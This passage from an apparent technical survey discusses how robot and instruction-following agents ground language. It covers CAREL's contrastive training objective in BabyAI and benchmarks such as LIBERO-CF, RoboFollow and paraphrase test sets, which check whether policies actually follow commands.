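### Aligning instructions with observations during training

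The earlier *CAREL* (Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues, 2024) tried to build the connection between words and image during reinforcement learning. It added a training objective that pulls an instruction's embedding toward those of observations from episodes that fulfilled the instruction. CAREL can be added to an existing agent with few changes, whereas FiLM and module networks build the connection into the network's structure.

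The agent learns from the environment's true reward in the usual way. After each batch, the program selects the successful episodes and computes the similarity of each one to each of their instructions:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(S_{\text{episode, instruction}} + S_{\text{episode, words}} + S_{\text{observations, instruction}} + S_{\text{observations, words}}\big)$$

Each term compares either the whole episode or its individual observations with either the whole instruction or its individual words. Where a term covers several observations or words, the best matches get the most weight. The program applies a contrastive loss like CLIP's to these similarities and adds it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.01. A learned reward with false positives would be risky here, because failed episodes would enter the loss as true matches.

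CAREL can also use the similarities to track progress through an instruction. If the agent has to visit a red box and a green ball before a blue key, the program monitors the score for the words about the red box. When that score reaches twice its average so far, the program usually hides those words from the agent, leaving only the ball and the key. The program rarely hides anything early in training, because the similarities aren't yet reliable.

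Saghafian and colleagues tested agents in BabyAI on combinations of colour and object, or orders of objects, that were not in the training data. The table gives success rates in per cent roughly halfway through training, without the tracking. The last task was too hard for either agent to finish learning.

| Task | Millions of steps | Baseline | With CAREL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit objects in sequence | 10 | 41 | 73 |
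| Open doors in order | 3 | 24 | 79 |
| Pick up an object by location | 5 | 35 | 53 |
| Put one object next to another | 7.5 | 34 | 63 |
| Mixed instructions | 20 | 20 | 28 |

When CAREL's agents had finished learning, they reached 93% on visiting objects and 97% on opening doors. The baseline reached 76% and 62% after the same number of steps. These figures mainly show faster learning, and each comes from only two training runs. CAREL's extra computation cut the speed from about 669 to 420 steps per second.

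CAREL would probably not solve the problem with the two rooms. Every successful episode in the grey room comes with "fetch the cup", so the model could minimize the loss by matching the word "cup" to grey walls. The objective can favor the correct match only if the training data distinguishes it from the alternatives.

### Tests to ask for

#### Swapped instructions

A tester should keep the scene the same and ask for a different task that is possible in it. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 such tasks. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of episodes and the object from the scene's usual task in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. Testers need both rates, because a low success rate alone could mean that the robot chose the right object and then dropped it.

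Fang and colleagues also removed the usual object from the scene in one group of tasks, and the share of episodes in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three policies. The usual object had therefore been distracting the robots from objects they could often reach.

#### Unseen combinations

A policy may follow commands containing "red", "blue", "push" and "pick up" but fail when a command combines these words in a new way. Guo and colleagues designed RoboFollow to test for this failure after training in which the policy needs the command to tell which task to do. The 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, which gives an entropy of 3.782 bits. The intent score measures whether the robot attempts the right task, even if it does it badly. The table gives averages, in per cent, over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

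| Policy | As in training | Objects moved | New combinations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| π0.5 with an empty instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |

The last row shows that π0.5 depended on the instruction after this training, unlike on most of LIBERO, but it still lost more than half its score on new combinations. Putting several tasks in each scene stops a policy from guessing the task from the scene, but the policy can still memorise one movement for each whole sentence. Guo and colleagues also tried stronger vision-language models and three other published remedies, and none eliminated the drop.

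#### Paraphrases

Rewording instructions tests whether a policy depends on the exact sentences used in training. LIBERO-Para, which *CoBoVLA* (2026) uses, contains 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions. In another test, *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) reports that rewording lowered a baseline policy's success rate from 39.2% to 35.0%.

Doing equally well under different wordings of a command is weak evidence by itself that a policy follows the command. A policy that goes left in every grey room passes this test because it ignores the command. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, therefore has a separate test that changes the requested object or setting. For paraphrases, it keeps the starting state and the success check fixed and compares the outcomes trial by trial, so a policy that fails under every wording doesn't count as robust.

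Reward models need the same check, since a robot should earn the same reward whether its owner says "cupboard" or "cabinet". *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests them with 21,673 paraphrased instructions for videos from RoboRewardBench.
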